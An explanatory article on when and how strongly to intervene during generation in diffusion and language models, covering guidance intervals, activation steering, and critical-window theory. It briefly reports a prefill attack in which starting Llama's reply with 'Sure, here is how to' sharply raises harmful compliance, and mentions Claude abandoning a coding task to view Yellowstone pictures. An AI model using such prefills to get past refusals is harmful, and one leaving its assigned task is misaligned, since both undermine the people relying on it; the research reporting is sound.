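# Timing and dose of interventions during generation in diffusion and language models

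## What does it mean to intervene while a model is generating?

Generative models build their output in stages. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it over dozens of steps. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each one through a stack of layers. An intervention is a change that a person or program makes between stages, such as pushing a denoising step harder towards the prompt, adding a vector to the numbers inside a layer, or writing a sentence into the model's reasoning. It differs from fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and from prompting because it acts on the computation or the half-finished output rather than only changing the instructions at the start.

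Anyone who intervenes has to choose a moment and an amount. What those choices amount to depends on how each kind of model generates.

### Diffusion sampling

A diffusion model is trained using a forward process that gradually turns each training example into pure noise, and the model learns to reverse that process, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. The model then generates new data by applying the reverse process to fresh noise.

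The noise level, written σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the noise still in the image. At each step a neural network, the denoiser D, takes the current image x and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, describe the path of the image by a differential equation:

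dx/dσ = −(D(x; σ) − x) / σ

As σ falls, the image moves towards the denoiser's current estimate. A computer follows this path in finite steps, and in the simplest scheme a step from σ down to σ′ gives

x′ = (σ′/σ) · x + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(x; σ)

which is a blend of the old image and the estimate. For Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use 32 steps, with σ going from 14.61 to 13.41 to 12.28 and eventually to 0.03 and 0. By the formula above, the first step mixes in only about 8% of the estimate. The last step replaces the image with the estimate altogether.

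Every estimate depends on the image so far, so an early change affects all the later steps. Timing also matters because the sample first drifts towards the average of the training data, and then its features appear roughly from coarse to fine, some of them settling within a short critical window. Guidance, the standard intervention on image models, pushes each step further towards the prompt than the denoiser would alone. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats guidance as an extra term in the velocity field that carries noise to data.

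Diffusion models can also generate text, usually by learning to fill in masked words. But most work on intervening in language models concerns models that write one token at a time.

### Language generation and the residual stream

Nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and each component of the network, in the description given by *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP) works on one token alone. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one layer's update for token i as

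h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again for the new token.

Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it, so a vector inserted at one layer is still part of the sum at the next, although later layers may add something that counters it. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, so an edit there can affect everything computed downstream of it.

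Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head as reading from the residual streams of the positions up to the current one and writing to the current stream. The head multiplies the current token's residual stream by a matrix to get a query q, and multiplies the stream of each token j up to the current one by two other matrices to get a key kⱼ and a value. It gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the key, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Software normally stores the keys and values of past tokens because the computation for every later token uses them.

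An edit to one token's residual stream can therefore affect later tokens too. It changes the stored key, which affects how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and the stored value, which is the information they receive from it. The edit can also change the word the model writes, which then becomes context for the rest of the text. Zhu and Zhu found that brief edits can have lasting effects, but their behavioural experiments do not separate the effect of the changed keys and values from that of the changed word.

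A chain of reasoning is the text that a model writes between a question and its final answer. Each step, such as a line of algebra, a check of an earlier result or a decision to try another method, may take dozens of tokens. The model generates the chain one token at a time, like any other text, but the final answer depends on it. A sentence inserted into the chain becomes part of the working from which the model continues.

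### Timing and dose

The timing of an intervention is the point during generation when it occurs. In an image model, this point is identified mainly by the denoising step, while in a language model it may be identified by the layer, token position or reasoning step.

Layers and tokens are easy to confuse. A model with 40 layers that writes a 300-token answer carries out 12,000 layer computations, 40 for each token. An intervention at an early layer, if it stays on for the whole answer, is applied to the first few computations in every group of 40, while an intervention at an early token is applied only to the first few groups. Changing the residual stream after layer 20 at the fifth token affects layers 21 to 40 for that token and, through the stored keys and values, the same layers for later tokens. The first 20 layers of the sixth token can change only if the edit leads the model to write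 a different token there.

Each denoising step in an image model runs every layer of a network, so an edit to the activations is made at a particular step and a particular layer. Layer numbers do not transfer well between models of different depth, so Zhu and Zhu searched for the best layer at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of each model's depth.

The dose of an intervention combines its strength at each site, the number of sites and how long it lasts. Adding a vector at one layer for 128 tokens makes 128 edits, and doing so at five layers makes 640, all at the same nominal strength. Multiplying strength, sites and duration gives only a rough idea of the dose, because later computation builds on earlier edits. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested guidance by switching it on or off at single denoising steps. These tests consistently underestimated the harm guidance did over a whole run, which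 suggested to them that the harm accumulates across consecutive steps.

### The basic steering rule

Activation steering, the most studied intervention inside language models, usually comes down to one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token, v is a steering vector associated with some behaviour, and α (alpha) is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

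The vector commonly comes from a difference of means. The experimenter collects a positive set of texts P that show the behaviour and a negative set N that do not, runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over P) − (mean of h over N)

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but suppose they had only two. If the positive texts gave (4, 1) and (2, 3), their mean would be (3, 2). If the negative texts gave (1, 2) and (1, 0), their mean would be (1, 1). The difference between the means would be v = (2, 1), and steering an activation of (0, 4) with α = 0.5 would move it to (1, 4.5). In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) sampled 500 responses of 300 new tokens for each set, then averaged over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. The method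 grew out of Activation Addition. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), Activation Addition took the difference between a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and averaging over many examples produced more robust vectors.

The subtraction works because it tends to cancel what the two sets share. Any other differences between the sets remain, so if the polite examples are also longer and more formal than the rude ones, the "politeness" vector will also encode length and formality.

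The size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α, so raw values of α from different papers are not comparable without conversion to a common scale. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list the tokens their models favoured at α = 200, without rescaling v after the subtraction. Zhu and Zhu scaled v to length one and set the coefficient to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 times the average length of an activation at that layer. A setting of 1 therefore adds a vector as long as a typical activation, which is a large push in any model.

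### Four meanings of "gradual"

Researchers and users often recommend gradual intervention over abrupt intervention, but the word covers four different things.

The simplest is a smaller strength: the same edit at the same sites, with a lower α throughout. Nothing unfolds over time.

A schedule changes an intervention's strength as generation proceeds. Zhu and Zhu compare several, with t counting tokens from the end of the prompt and c₀ the starting coefficient. Linear decay uses c₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0) and reaches zero at token K. Exponential decay uses c₀ · exp(−t/τ) and never reaches zero. With their setting of τ = 128, 37% of the starting strength remains after 128 tokens. Their own method, Prefix Steering, holds the coefficient constant for the first k tokens and then cuts it to zero. In an image model, the equivalent is a guidance weight that varies with the noise level.

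Multi-step steering replaces one large move with many small ones, all at the same layer and the same token. *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for relying too much on a single step. Splitting the move makes a difference only if the method recomputes the direction after each step, as ODESteer does. With a fixed vector, adding αv/10 ten times gives the same result as adding αv once. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also recomputes the direction, taking K steps along the surface of a sphere. Raising K there shortens each step and lets the path curve, but leaves its total length unchanged.

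In partial movement the intervention has a destination and goes only some of the way. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a map T from activations on one set of texts to activations on another, for example from toxic to non-toxic, and then apply

(1 − λ)a + λT(a)

where a is the current activation and λ (lambda) runs from 0, no change, to 1, the full move. If T only adds a constant β, the formula reduces to a + λβ, which is ordinary steering with a ceiling on the strength. Their preferred map also rescales the activation, T(a) = ωa + β, and the size of the push then depends on where the activation already is. An added vector has no such natural stopping point, and Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this makes its strength harder to interpret and less dependable across models and layers. They used the same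 approach on image models.

An intervention can be gradual in one of these senses and abrupt in another. A hundred tiny changes at the first token may add up to a very large edit that appears in the text all at once. A schedule that raises the strength slowly may still end at a strength that leaves the model in states unlike any it reaches on its own.

### How researchers measure the effect

For images the usual score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score compares the means m and covariances C of the two collections:

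FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. FID is calculated over a set of images, so it can't be used to score a single image. It does get worse when a generator's images are sharp but too similar, which matters because strong guidance reduces variety. FID is not definitive, however. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also computed a distance using features from a newer network, DINOv2, and somewhat different guidance settings scored best.

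Researchers commonly use a second language model to judge text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering, has the judge score each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, so a weak score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average: 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A response that endlessly repeats the target word therefore gets a low score, which is appropriate.

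Judges are imperfect. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) scored 1,200 continuations by hand and compared their scores with the judge's. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for concept presence, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. They also warn against perplexity, a common stand-in for fluency that measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It favors repetitive text, which is highly predictable, and penalizes good but unusual prose.

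Two further measures track damage to the model as a whole. Cross-entropy measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text. Benchmark accuracy measures how many questions it still answers correctly, often on MMLU or MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice tests of knowledge) or MATH-500 (mathematics problems). Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to writing because the model only has to pick a letter.

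The control-capability trade-off is the balance between the wanted behaviour and these costs. Testing a method at a single strength reveals little, because almost any method looks harmless at a low enough strength and effective at a high enough one. It is better to test each method at many strengths and plot control against capability as a curve. One method is better than another wherever it gives more control for the same loss of capability. An experimenter who needs a single setting has to limit how much capability can be lost. Zhu and Zhu, for example, choose the setting with the most control among those that keep at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score.

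The shape of the curve also depends on which side effects are counted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on two models and averaged eleven kinds of side effect, from lost mathematical ability to changes in social bias. Some steering methods beat a well-written prompt on AxBench's three-part score, but none produced more of the target concept than the prompt without also doing more damage across the eleven side effects on average.

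## Why are some steps of generation more decisive than others?

The timing of an intervention matters because the class of an image or the answer to a mathematics problem can go from undecided to settled within a few steps. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) explain these critical windows with a single theory that covers both diffusion models and models that write token by token. One of their opening examples is a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude abruptly left a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone.

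### The forward-reverse experiment

The theory is built around an experiment in which researchers add noise to a finished sample, such as a picture of a cat, let the diffusion model denoise it, and check whether the new picture still shows a cat. It almost always does if they add only a little noise. A lot of noise removes every trace of the cat, and the model may then produce any image it can.

For a language model, the experimenter deletes the last tokens of a text and has the model generate them again. If only the last sentence of a story about a cat is deleted, the new version will still be about a cat, but if the deletion starts before the cat is first mentioned, the new version may be about a dog.

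The amount of damage, t, is the noise level for an image or the number of deleted tokens for a text. Generation runs from high t to zero. Repeating the experiment at many values of t gives a curve of how often the feature survives, and a critical window is a range of t where the curve is steep.

A similar experiment saves a half-finished sample during generation and restarts from there. For a language model, this is equivalent to cutting a finished text short and regenerating the rest, because the shortened text is a state the model passed through. For an image model, the two experiments differ because adding fresh noise to a finished picture produces a different noisy image from the one that led to it. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, expected fresh noise to put the thresholds at somewhat lower noise levels than restarting from a saved sample would, because the added noise can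 itself change the feature.

### The theorem

Li and colleagues treat everything a model can produce as a mixture of sub-populations, each with its own distribution pᵢ and a weight wᵢ for its share of the samples:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Experimenters choose how to divide the outputs based on the question they are studying, for example into cats and dogs, right and wrong answers, or safe and unsafe replies.

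The theorem measures how different two distributions P and Q are by their total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |P(x) − Q(x)| dx

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same thing. If a sample is equally likely to come from P or Q, the best possible guess about which one produced it is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. A distance of 0.08 therefore allows 54% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss.

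Now let A be the brown cats, B all cats, and R everything that is not a cat. Write Aₜ, Bₜ and Rₜ for the same groups after damage t. The theorem needs two conditions, for some small number ε:

TV(Aₜ, Bₜ) ≤ ε

TV(Bₜ, Rₜ) ≥ 1 − ε²

In words, damaged brown cats look like damaged cats in general, but damaged cats still look different from everything else. If both conditions hold, then damaging brown cats by t and regenerating them gives a distribution A′ that is close to the distribution of all cats:

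TV(A′, B) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

Here W is the total weight of R divided by the total weight of B. The regenerated animal is a cat of any colour, so at that point in generation the species is settled but the colour is not. The critical window for colour runs from that point to the lower level of damage at which brown cats become clearly distinguishable from everything else.

The proof gets the bound by adding two errors. Damaged brown cats and damaged cats in general are within ε of each other, and running the same generator on both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the regenerated pictures are also within ε. The generator might still turn a damaged cat into a dog, because its input isn't labeled as a cat. By Bayes' rule, the chance of this is the probability that the damaged picture came from R, and the second condition keeps the average of that probability below max(1, W) · ε/√2.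 The proof requires the damage to happen in stages, each depending only on the one before. Adding noise and deleting tokens both work this way, so the theorem covers both.

The bound is weaker for rare features. With ε = 0.05, it is 0.085 if cats make up half of all pictures, but 0.37 if they make up a tenth. There may also be no value of t that meets both conditions, in which case the theorem does not apply.

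It also doesn't guarantee that a window is narrow. Li and colleagues calculate the width for specific cases, including a text diffusion model that can produce only two documents. The forward process masks each token with probability t, and the choice stays open only while the masks cover every position where the documents differ. By their formula, with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 differing positions, the window runs from 99.995% to 99.4% masked. With 10 differing positions, it runs from 99.5% to 55%. The choice is therefore made early and suddenly when the documents differ in many positions, but may be spread over nearly half of the process when they differ in only a few.

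### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that a model's outputs are single numbers. Half come from a bell curve centred at +10 and half from one centred at −10, each with variance 1. Noise of standard deviation σ leaves the centres alone and raises each variance to 1 + σ². The distance between the noisy curves is

TV = 2Φ(10/√(1 + σ²)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a noisy value y, the odds that it came from the +10 curve are exp(20y/(1 + σ²)) to 1. Averaging over y gives the result of the forward-reverse experiment:

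| Noise level σ | Distance between the noisy curves | Chance that a sample from the +10 curve returns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 99.9% |

At σ = 100, a value of +15 barely favors one curve over the other, with odds of 1.03 to 1. At σ = 10, the same value gives odds of about 20 to 1. The choice between the curves is still open at σ = 100 and almost settled at σ = 3, so the decisive steps lie between those two noise levels.

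### Speciation

Physicists had already studied this kind of split in diffusion models. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, called it speciation, by analogy with evolution, and gave a formula for when it happens:

Λe^(−2t) = 1, or t = ½ log Λ

Here t is how long the forward process has been adding noise, and Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. In terms of the noise level σ, the formula is σ² = Λ − 1, so speciation occurs when the noise is about as large as the main difference in the data. The two bell curves together have a variance of 101, so speciation occurs at σ = 10.

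They tested the formula by pausing generation, making two copies of the partly generated sample, completing each with its own random noise, and checking whether both ended in the same class. The chance of a match rises from 0.5 to 1 as the pause moves later. For mixtures of two high-dimensional Gaussians, it is about 0.775 at speciation, which agrees with the 77% in the table.

Biroli and colleagues then repeated the test on five image datasets, each reduced to two classes, such as pandas and seashores. The predicted times ranged from 0.56 to 2.05. When they divided each dataset's time axis by its predicted time, the five curves had very similar shapes, which is good evidence that a single number from the data can locate the main split.

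These calculations were not rigorous proofs. Li and Chen proved bounds for diffusion models whose data form a mixture of well-behaved clusters, each with a single peak. The 2025 theorem removed that restriction and a dependence on the number of dimensions.

*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the idea to data made of discrete symbols and derives the same logarithmic dependence on Λ. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) offers another way to find the window, which is to look for the point where uncertainty about the class changes fastest. But the speciation time has more than one definition. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the moment when a sample commits to a class from the moment when new valleys appear in the landscape that guides it. New valleys can appear while the original one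 is still intact, so two researchers using different definitions could correctly give different times for the same model.

### Hierarchies of features

A single sample usually passes through several windows, and each one narrows the range of possible outputs. Li and colleagues describe this as a tree whose root contains everything the model can produce. Each branch splits a group into smaller groups, and the leaves are the most specific kinds of output.

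To illustrate the theory, the researchers had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in five blanks with two options each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They then cut the completed text at different points and had the model regenerate the rest, using 10,000 generations. The chance of getting the original answers back rose in steps, exactly where the theory predicted. This was an easy test, since the first answer can't change once the kept text includes "Pirate".

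The order in which features settle depends on how the forward process destroys information. Gaussian noise blurs all differences at once, so a diffusion model's tree tends to be shallow. For clusters with randomly placed centres, one of the cases Li and colleagues analyse, the number of levels stays constant as the number of dimensions grows. Deleting tokens from the end of a text removes one choice at a time, so the tree can have as many levels as the text has tokens. Two models could therefore learn the same distribution but settle its features in different orders. The theory applies to text as well as images, but the position of a particular window does not carry over from one to the other.

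### Critical windows in reasoning

The main experiments used the same Llama model and two others of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-7B-Instruct, on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. For 400 questions from each benchmark, Li and colleagues took a model's step-by-step answer, cut it off at a series of points, and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. They identified a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between one cut and the next.

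On MATH, a set of competition problems, windows appeared in 42.2% of Llama's answers, 30.2% of Phi's and 16.6% of Qwen's. Some windows coincided with real progress, such as the passage in one of Phi's solutions where the correct formula first appears.

Answers with a window were wrong more often. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between answers without a window and answers with one.

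| Benchmark | Llama | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 53 | 50 | 38 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 73 | 28 | 40 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| MATH | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 44 | 42 | 55 |

The gap is positive in all 21 cases, but part of it follows from the definition of a critical window. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. A correct answer starts with a survival rate of 0.8, so the rate cannot jump by 0.5 unless it falls first. A wrong answer starts at 0.2 or less and has to rise to 1, which leaves far more room for a large jump. Wrong answers would therefore tend to have more critical windows even if nothing special happened at the moment of error. The results show that many wrong answers become likely quite suddenly, but they don't show that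 critical windows cause mistakes.

Which steps appear decisive also depends on the method of measurement. When Li and colleagues stopped Llama partway through its reasoning and prompted it for the answer directly, it gave the original answer less often than when it was allowed to finish. The difference was much larger on the two mathematics benchmarks than on the others. Halfway through a calculation, the text may already make one answer likely even though the model can't yet produce it directly.

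### Is a decisive step a good place to intervene?

In the bell-curve example, the step at which a feature settles is also the best step to change it with a single push, provided the push is measured relative to the spread of the noisy curve. By the odds formula, giving a sample at +10 a 90% chance of ending on the −10 curve takes a push of 1,109 at σ = 100, 21 at σ = 10 or 11 at σ = 3. These are 11, 2.1 and 3.5 standard deviations of the noisy curve, so the push at σ = 10, inside the window, disturbs the sample least. Earlier, a push of that size has little effect because the noise is so large. Later, a push has to move the sample across a gap where natural samples are rare.

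This holds only when the sampler adds fresh randomness as it runs. Many image samplers are deterministic, including the one described earlier by a differential equation, so the starting noise fixes the outcome. In this example, every positive starting value leads to the +10 curve, and a push just past zero is enough to switch it. For the median sample heading to +10, that push is about 0.7 standard deviations at σ = 100, 1.0 at σ = 10 and 3.2 at σ = 3, so the earliest push is the smallest in standard deviations. With both kinds of sampler, the required push grows once the window has passed, so the window is more useful as a deadline than as an ideal time to intervene.

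Experiments on real models fit this reading. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.2 3B Instruct towards a chosen answer, starting from each token of its reasoning. In one problem about the price of a book, the word "loss" sharply shifted the likely answer from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. Steering towards the profit worked fairly well when it began before that word, but almost never when it began after. Across four examples, steering success correlated with the model's chance of reaching the target answer unaided, with an average correlation of 0.64 (on logarithmic scales).

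Zur and colleagues used only four examples, and they picked questions on which the model was already unsure. They steered from the starting token to the end of the answer, so starting earlier also increased the dose. The sudden drop at "loss" is hard to explain by dose alone, because starting one token later barely shortens the steering. But the experiment does not show that steering only at the decisive token would have been enough.

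In image generation, the right moment to intervene depends on the feature being changed. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, edited the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, during the early, middle and final parts of generation. They tried to move an object (a bee, a book or a dog) into a chosen quarter of the image, or to give the whole image a style, such as cartoon. Early edits moved the objects, but only at high strength. Early style edits rearranged the scene without producing the style, whatever the strength. In the middle part, style edits worked but attempts to move objects failed, and one attempt to move a book turned a teacup into a second book. In the final part, both kinds of edit changed fine texture at most.

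The same experiments show that a feature can be predicted from activations before it is fixed. Tinaz and colleagues used activations from the first denoising step to roughly predict where objects would appear, with an average overlap of about 0.26 between predicted and actual regions (1 would be perfect). The layout could still be changed at that stage.

The start of a reply is the one decisive point where outside intervention plainly works. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful requests and began its reply with increasingly long portions of the phrase "Sure, here is how to". The rate of harmful answers jumped after only a few tokens. Refusals and compliant answers usually differ from the first words, so the theory predicts a decisive window there.

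Still, the theorem describes a model that generates without intervention. Li and colleagues extend it to text that comes partly from another source, such as the questions in a list of worked examples. The extension assumes that the inserted text is equally likely under every sub-population, and so gives no evidence about which one the sample belongs to. An edit designed to change the outcome violates that assumption.

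The direction of an intervention may matter as much as its timing. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, for a particular family of mixtures, a small error in the score (the field that guides denoising) shifts the speciation time only through its component along one critical direction. A deliberate push also changes the score, so a well-timed push in the wrong direction might barely affect the split. Experiments on guidance itself are needed to test whether it works best in a limited range of noise levels.

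### Can anyone see a window coming?

The forward-reverse experiment begins only after the sample is finished, but to use a window, someone has to recognise it while the model is still generating.

Resampling at every token is too slow for that. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used it on GPT-3.5 and found single tokens that took the model from low to high confidence in an answer, but Zur and colleagues estimate that analysing one completed text this way takes millions of tokens. They instead tried to predict the likely outcomes from the model's activations. A linear probe had an error of 0.11, against 0.19 for a probe that used a different model's activations on the same text, so the activations contain information about the outcome that the words alone do not. However, the probe estimates how uncertain the outcome is at the current token, not when it will be settled. Testing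 on held-out tokens also made the task easier, because neighbouring tokens in the same text have similar outcomes.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, came closer to a practical detector. They cut chains of reasoning after each sentence, forced an immediate answer and recorded the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, though this figure covers only chains in which reasoning raised confidence considerably. The sentence with the largest rise came after 13–23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, so a fixed rule such as "intervene a third of the way through" would not transfer between models.

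Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to detect from activations when the model had settled on an answer. On MATH-500, the probes fired exactly at the decisive sentence in 27% of chains for gpt-oss-20b, 15% for gemma-4-26B and 4% for Qwen3-14B. Most other detections came later, which is early enough to cut off unnecessary reasoning but late for changing the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers after the decisive sentence in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, although the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning.

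Decisive steps may be easier to predict from earlier attempts at the same problem. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned through MATH-500 problems, separate attempts at a problem often passed through the same temporary answers at similar relative positions. Someone who can run a problem several times might therefore learn roughly where the decisive steps fall before intervening in the next run.

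## When should guidance be applied in a diffusion model?

Studies of guidance offer some of the best evidence on timing, because almost every image generator uses guidance and a program can change its strength at any denoising step. The convention was to keep the strength constant throughout. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance was harmful at high noise levels, useful at middle ones and largely unnecessary at low ones. Much of the later work on schedules builds on that result.

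### Classifier-free guidance

The usual method is classifier-free guidance (CFG). At each step the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt or class label and once without it, and combines the two estimates of the clean image:

D = w · D(conditional) + (1 − w) · D(unconditional)

The guidance weight w is 1 for ordinary conditional generation. Any higher value extrapolates. If the conditional estimate of some quantity is 1 and the unconditional estimate is −1, then w = 6 gives 6 × 1 + (−5) × (−1) = 11. The two estimates are only 2 apart, but the guided one lies 10 beyond the conditional one. Rearranging the formula shows why:

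D = D(conditional) + (w − 1) · (D(conditional) − D(unconditional))

The push therefore depends on both w and the gap between the estimates. This gap changes as the noise falls, so the push varies even when w is constant.

A single network usually makes both estimates. Its developers hide the label from 10–20% of the training examples, so it also learns to denoise without one.

Guidance would be unnecessary with a perfect denoiser, since the conditional estimate alone would reproduce the data, but real denoisers make mistakes. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, trained small models on one-dimensional data with one class around +1 and another around −1. Guidance bent the sampling paths away from the boundary between the classes, and higher weights bent them further. They argue that models learn the region near a boundary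 poorly because the classes mix there, so avoiding it makes the output clearer. Avoiding it also reduces variety, because some real images are ambiguous.

### The limited guidance interval

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show how the damage happens in a one-dimensional example with exact denoisers. The class has two modes, or clusters of likely values, and the guidance weight w is 6. With constant guidance, the unconditional estimate pushes samples far outside the noisy data during the early steps, and one mode almost disappears from the results. Turning guidance off at high noise restores both modes, while turning it off at low noise changes little.

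As a simplified example, suppose half the examples of a class are at 0 and half at 2, and the average over all classes is 0. When the noise is very high, each denoiser can do little better than return an average, so the conditional estimate is about 1 and the unconditional one about 0. If guidance multiplies this difference by 6, the guided estimate is about 6. Every sample then moves towards 6, which is closer to the cluster at 2, even if the sample would otherwise have reached the cluster at 0.

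In an example with exact denoisers, guidance can only do harm, so we need trained models to test whether limiting it to an interval of noise levels helps in practice. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the guidance weight w above 1 for noise levels between a lower and an upper limit, and set it to 1 at all other levels. They searched a grid of weights and limits for three models trained on ImageNet-512, a standard set of labelled photographs at 512 × 512 pixels. The table gives the settings with the best FID.

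| Model | Constant guidance | Limited interval | Guided noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-XXL | FID 1.81 (w = 1.2) | FID 1.40 (w = 2.0) | 0.19 to 1.61 |
| EDM2-S | FID 2.23 (w = 1.4) | FID 1.68 (w = 2.1) | 0.28 to 2.90 |
| DiT-XL/2 | FID 3.04 (w = 1.5) | FID 2.40 (w = 2.5) | 0.34 to 1.02 |

The score of 1.40 was a record for the dataset. EDM2-S with guidance limited to an interval also beat EDM2-XXL with constant guidance, even though it has less than a fifth as many parameters.

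With its best guidance interval, EDM2-XXL used guidance on only 6 of its 32 steps. By the formula for its noise levels, 17 unguided steps come before these and 9 come after. The total dose, measured by adding up w − 1 over the steps, was 6.0, close to the 6.4 of the best constant setting. For DiT, which guided 75 of 250 steps, the total fell from 125 to 112.5, while for EDM2-S it fell more sharply, from 12.8 to 7.7. Steps at different noise levels are not strictly comparable, but most of the improvement seems to come from when the models received guidance rather than how much they received.

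Applying guidance only within an interval also made the choice of guidance weight, w, less critical. With constant guidance, FID worsened quickly once w passed its best value, but with an interval it stayed good over a wide range of higher weights. The gain was mainly in recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generator covers. Precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, barely changed.

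The best interval depends on the measure. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the EDM2 models with DINOv2 features, the best interval shifted upward to 0.60–5.00 and the best guidance weights rose to about 3. The best interval depended little on the number of steps. With the same interval, EDM2-S improved from 2.49 to 1.84 at 16 steps and from 2.27 to 1.70 at 64 steps.

### What the two ends of the interval do

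The upper noise limit of the guidance interval matters more than the lower one. In sweeps of the upper limit, FID rose when guidance extended into high noise, and also when the interval became too narrow to help much. The lower limit had a weak effect, so guidance at low noise mostly wastes computation. Tuning therefore takes fairly little work, because an experimenter can leave the lower limit at zero, find the best upper limit, and then raise the lower one.

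On Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers chose settings by eye, guiding half the steps (noise levels 0.28 to 5.42) with a weight of 16. Raising the upper limit simplified the layout and oversaturated the colours. Lowering it too far made the picture cluttered and the colours dull. With guidance limited to the chosen interval, raising the weight sharpened details while mostly leaving the composition alone. Sampling was also over 20% faster because unguided steps need only one run of the denoiser. These observations are weaker evidence than the ImageNet sweeps, but they suggest which visual changes the FID scores reflect.

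In the same study, weighting functions that faded guidance in and out did no better than a plain on-off interval. The study's single-step test, mentioned earlier, suggested that the harm accumulates.

Single steps may look less harmful partly because FID squares the distance between average features. If ten steps each shift the average by 0.1 in the same direction, the total shift is 1 and the squared distance is also 1. If each step is tested separately, it adds only 0.01, and the ten results sum to 0.1.

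### Why early guidance costs variety

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, work out the process for classes with several modes. They assume that the data as a whole form one Gaussian and that each class is a mixture of narrower ones. Their analysis divides sampling into three stages:

- At high noise, guidance pulls samples towards w times the average of the class. That point lies too far out, and usually on the side of the dominant mode.
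- At middle noise, the modes separate and each sample heads for one of them. Guidance speeds this up but does not close off the region that leads to a weaker mode. The trouble is that few samples are still in that region after the first stage.
- At low noise, guidance squeezes samples towards the centre of their mode, which removes small variations.

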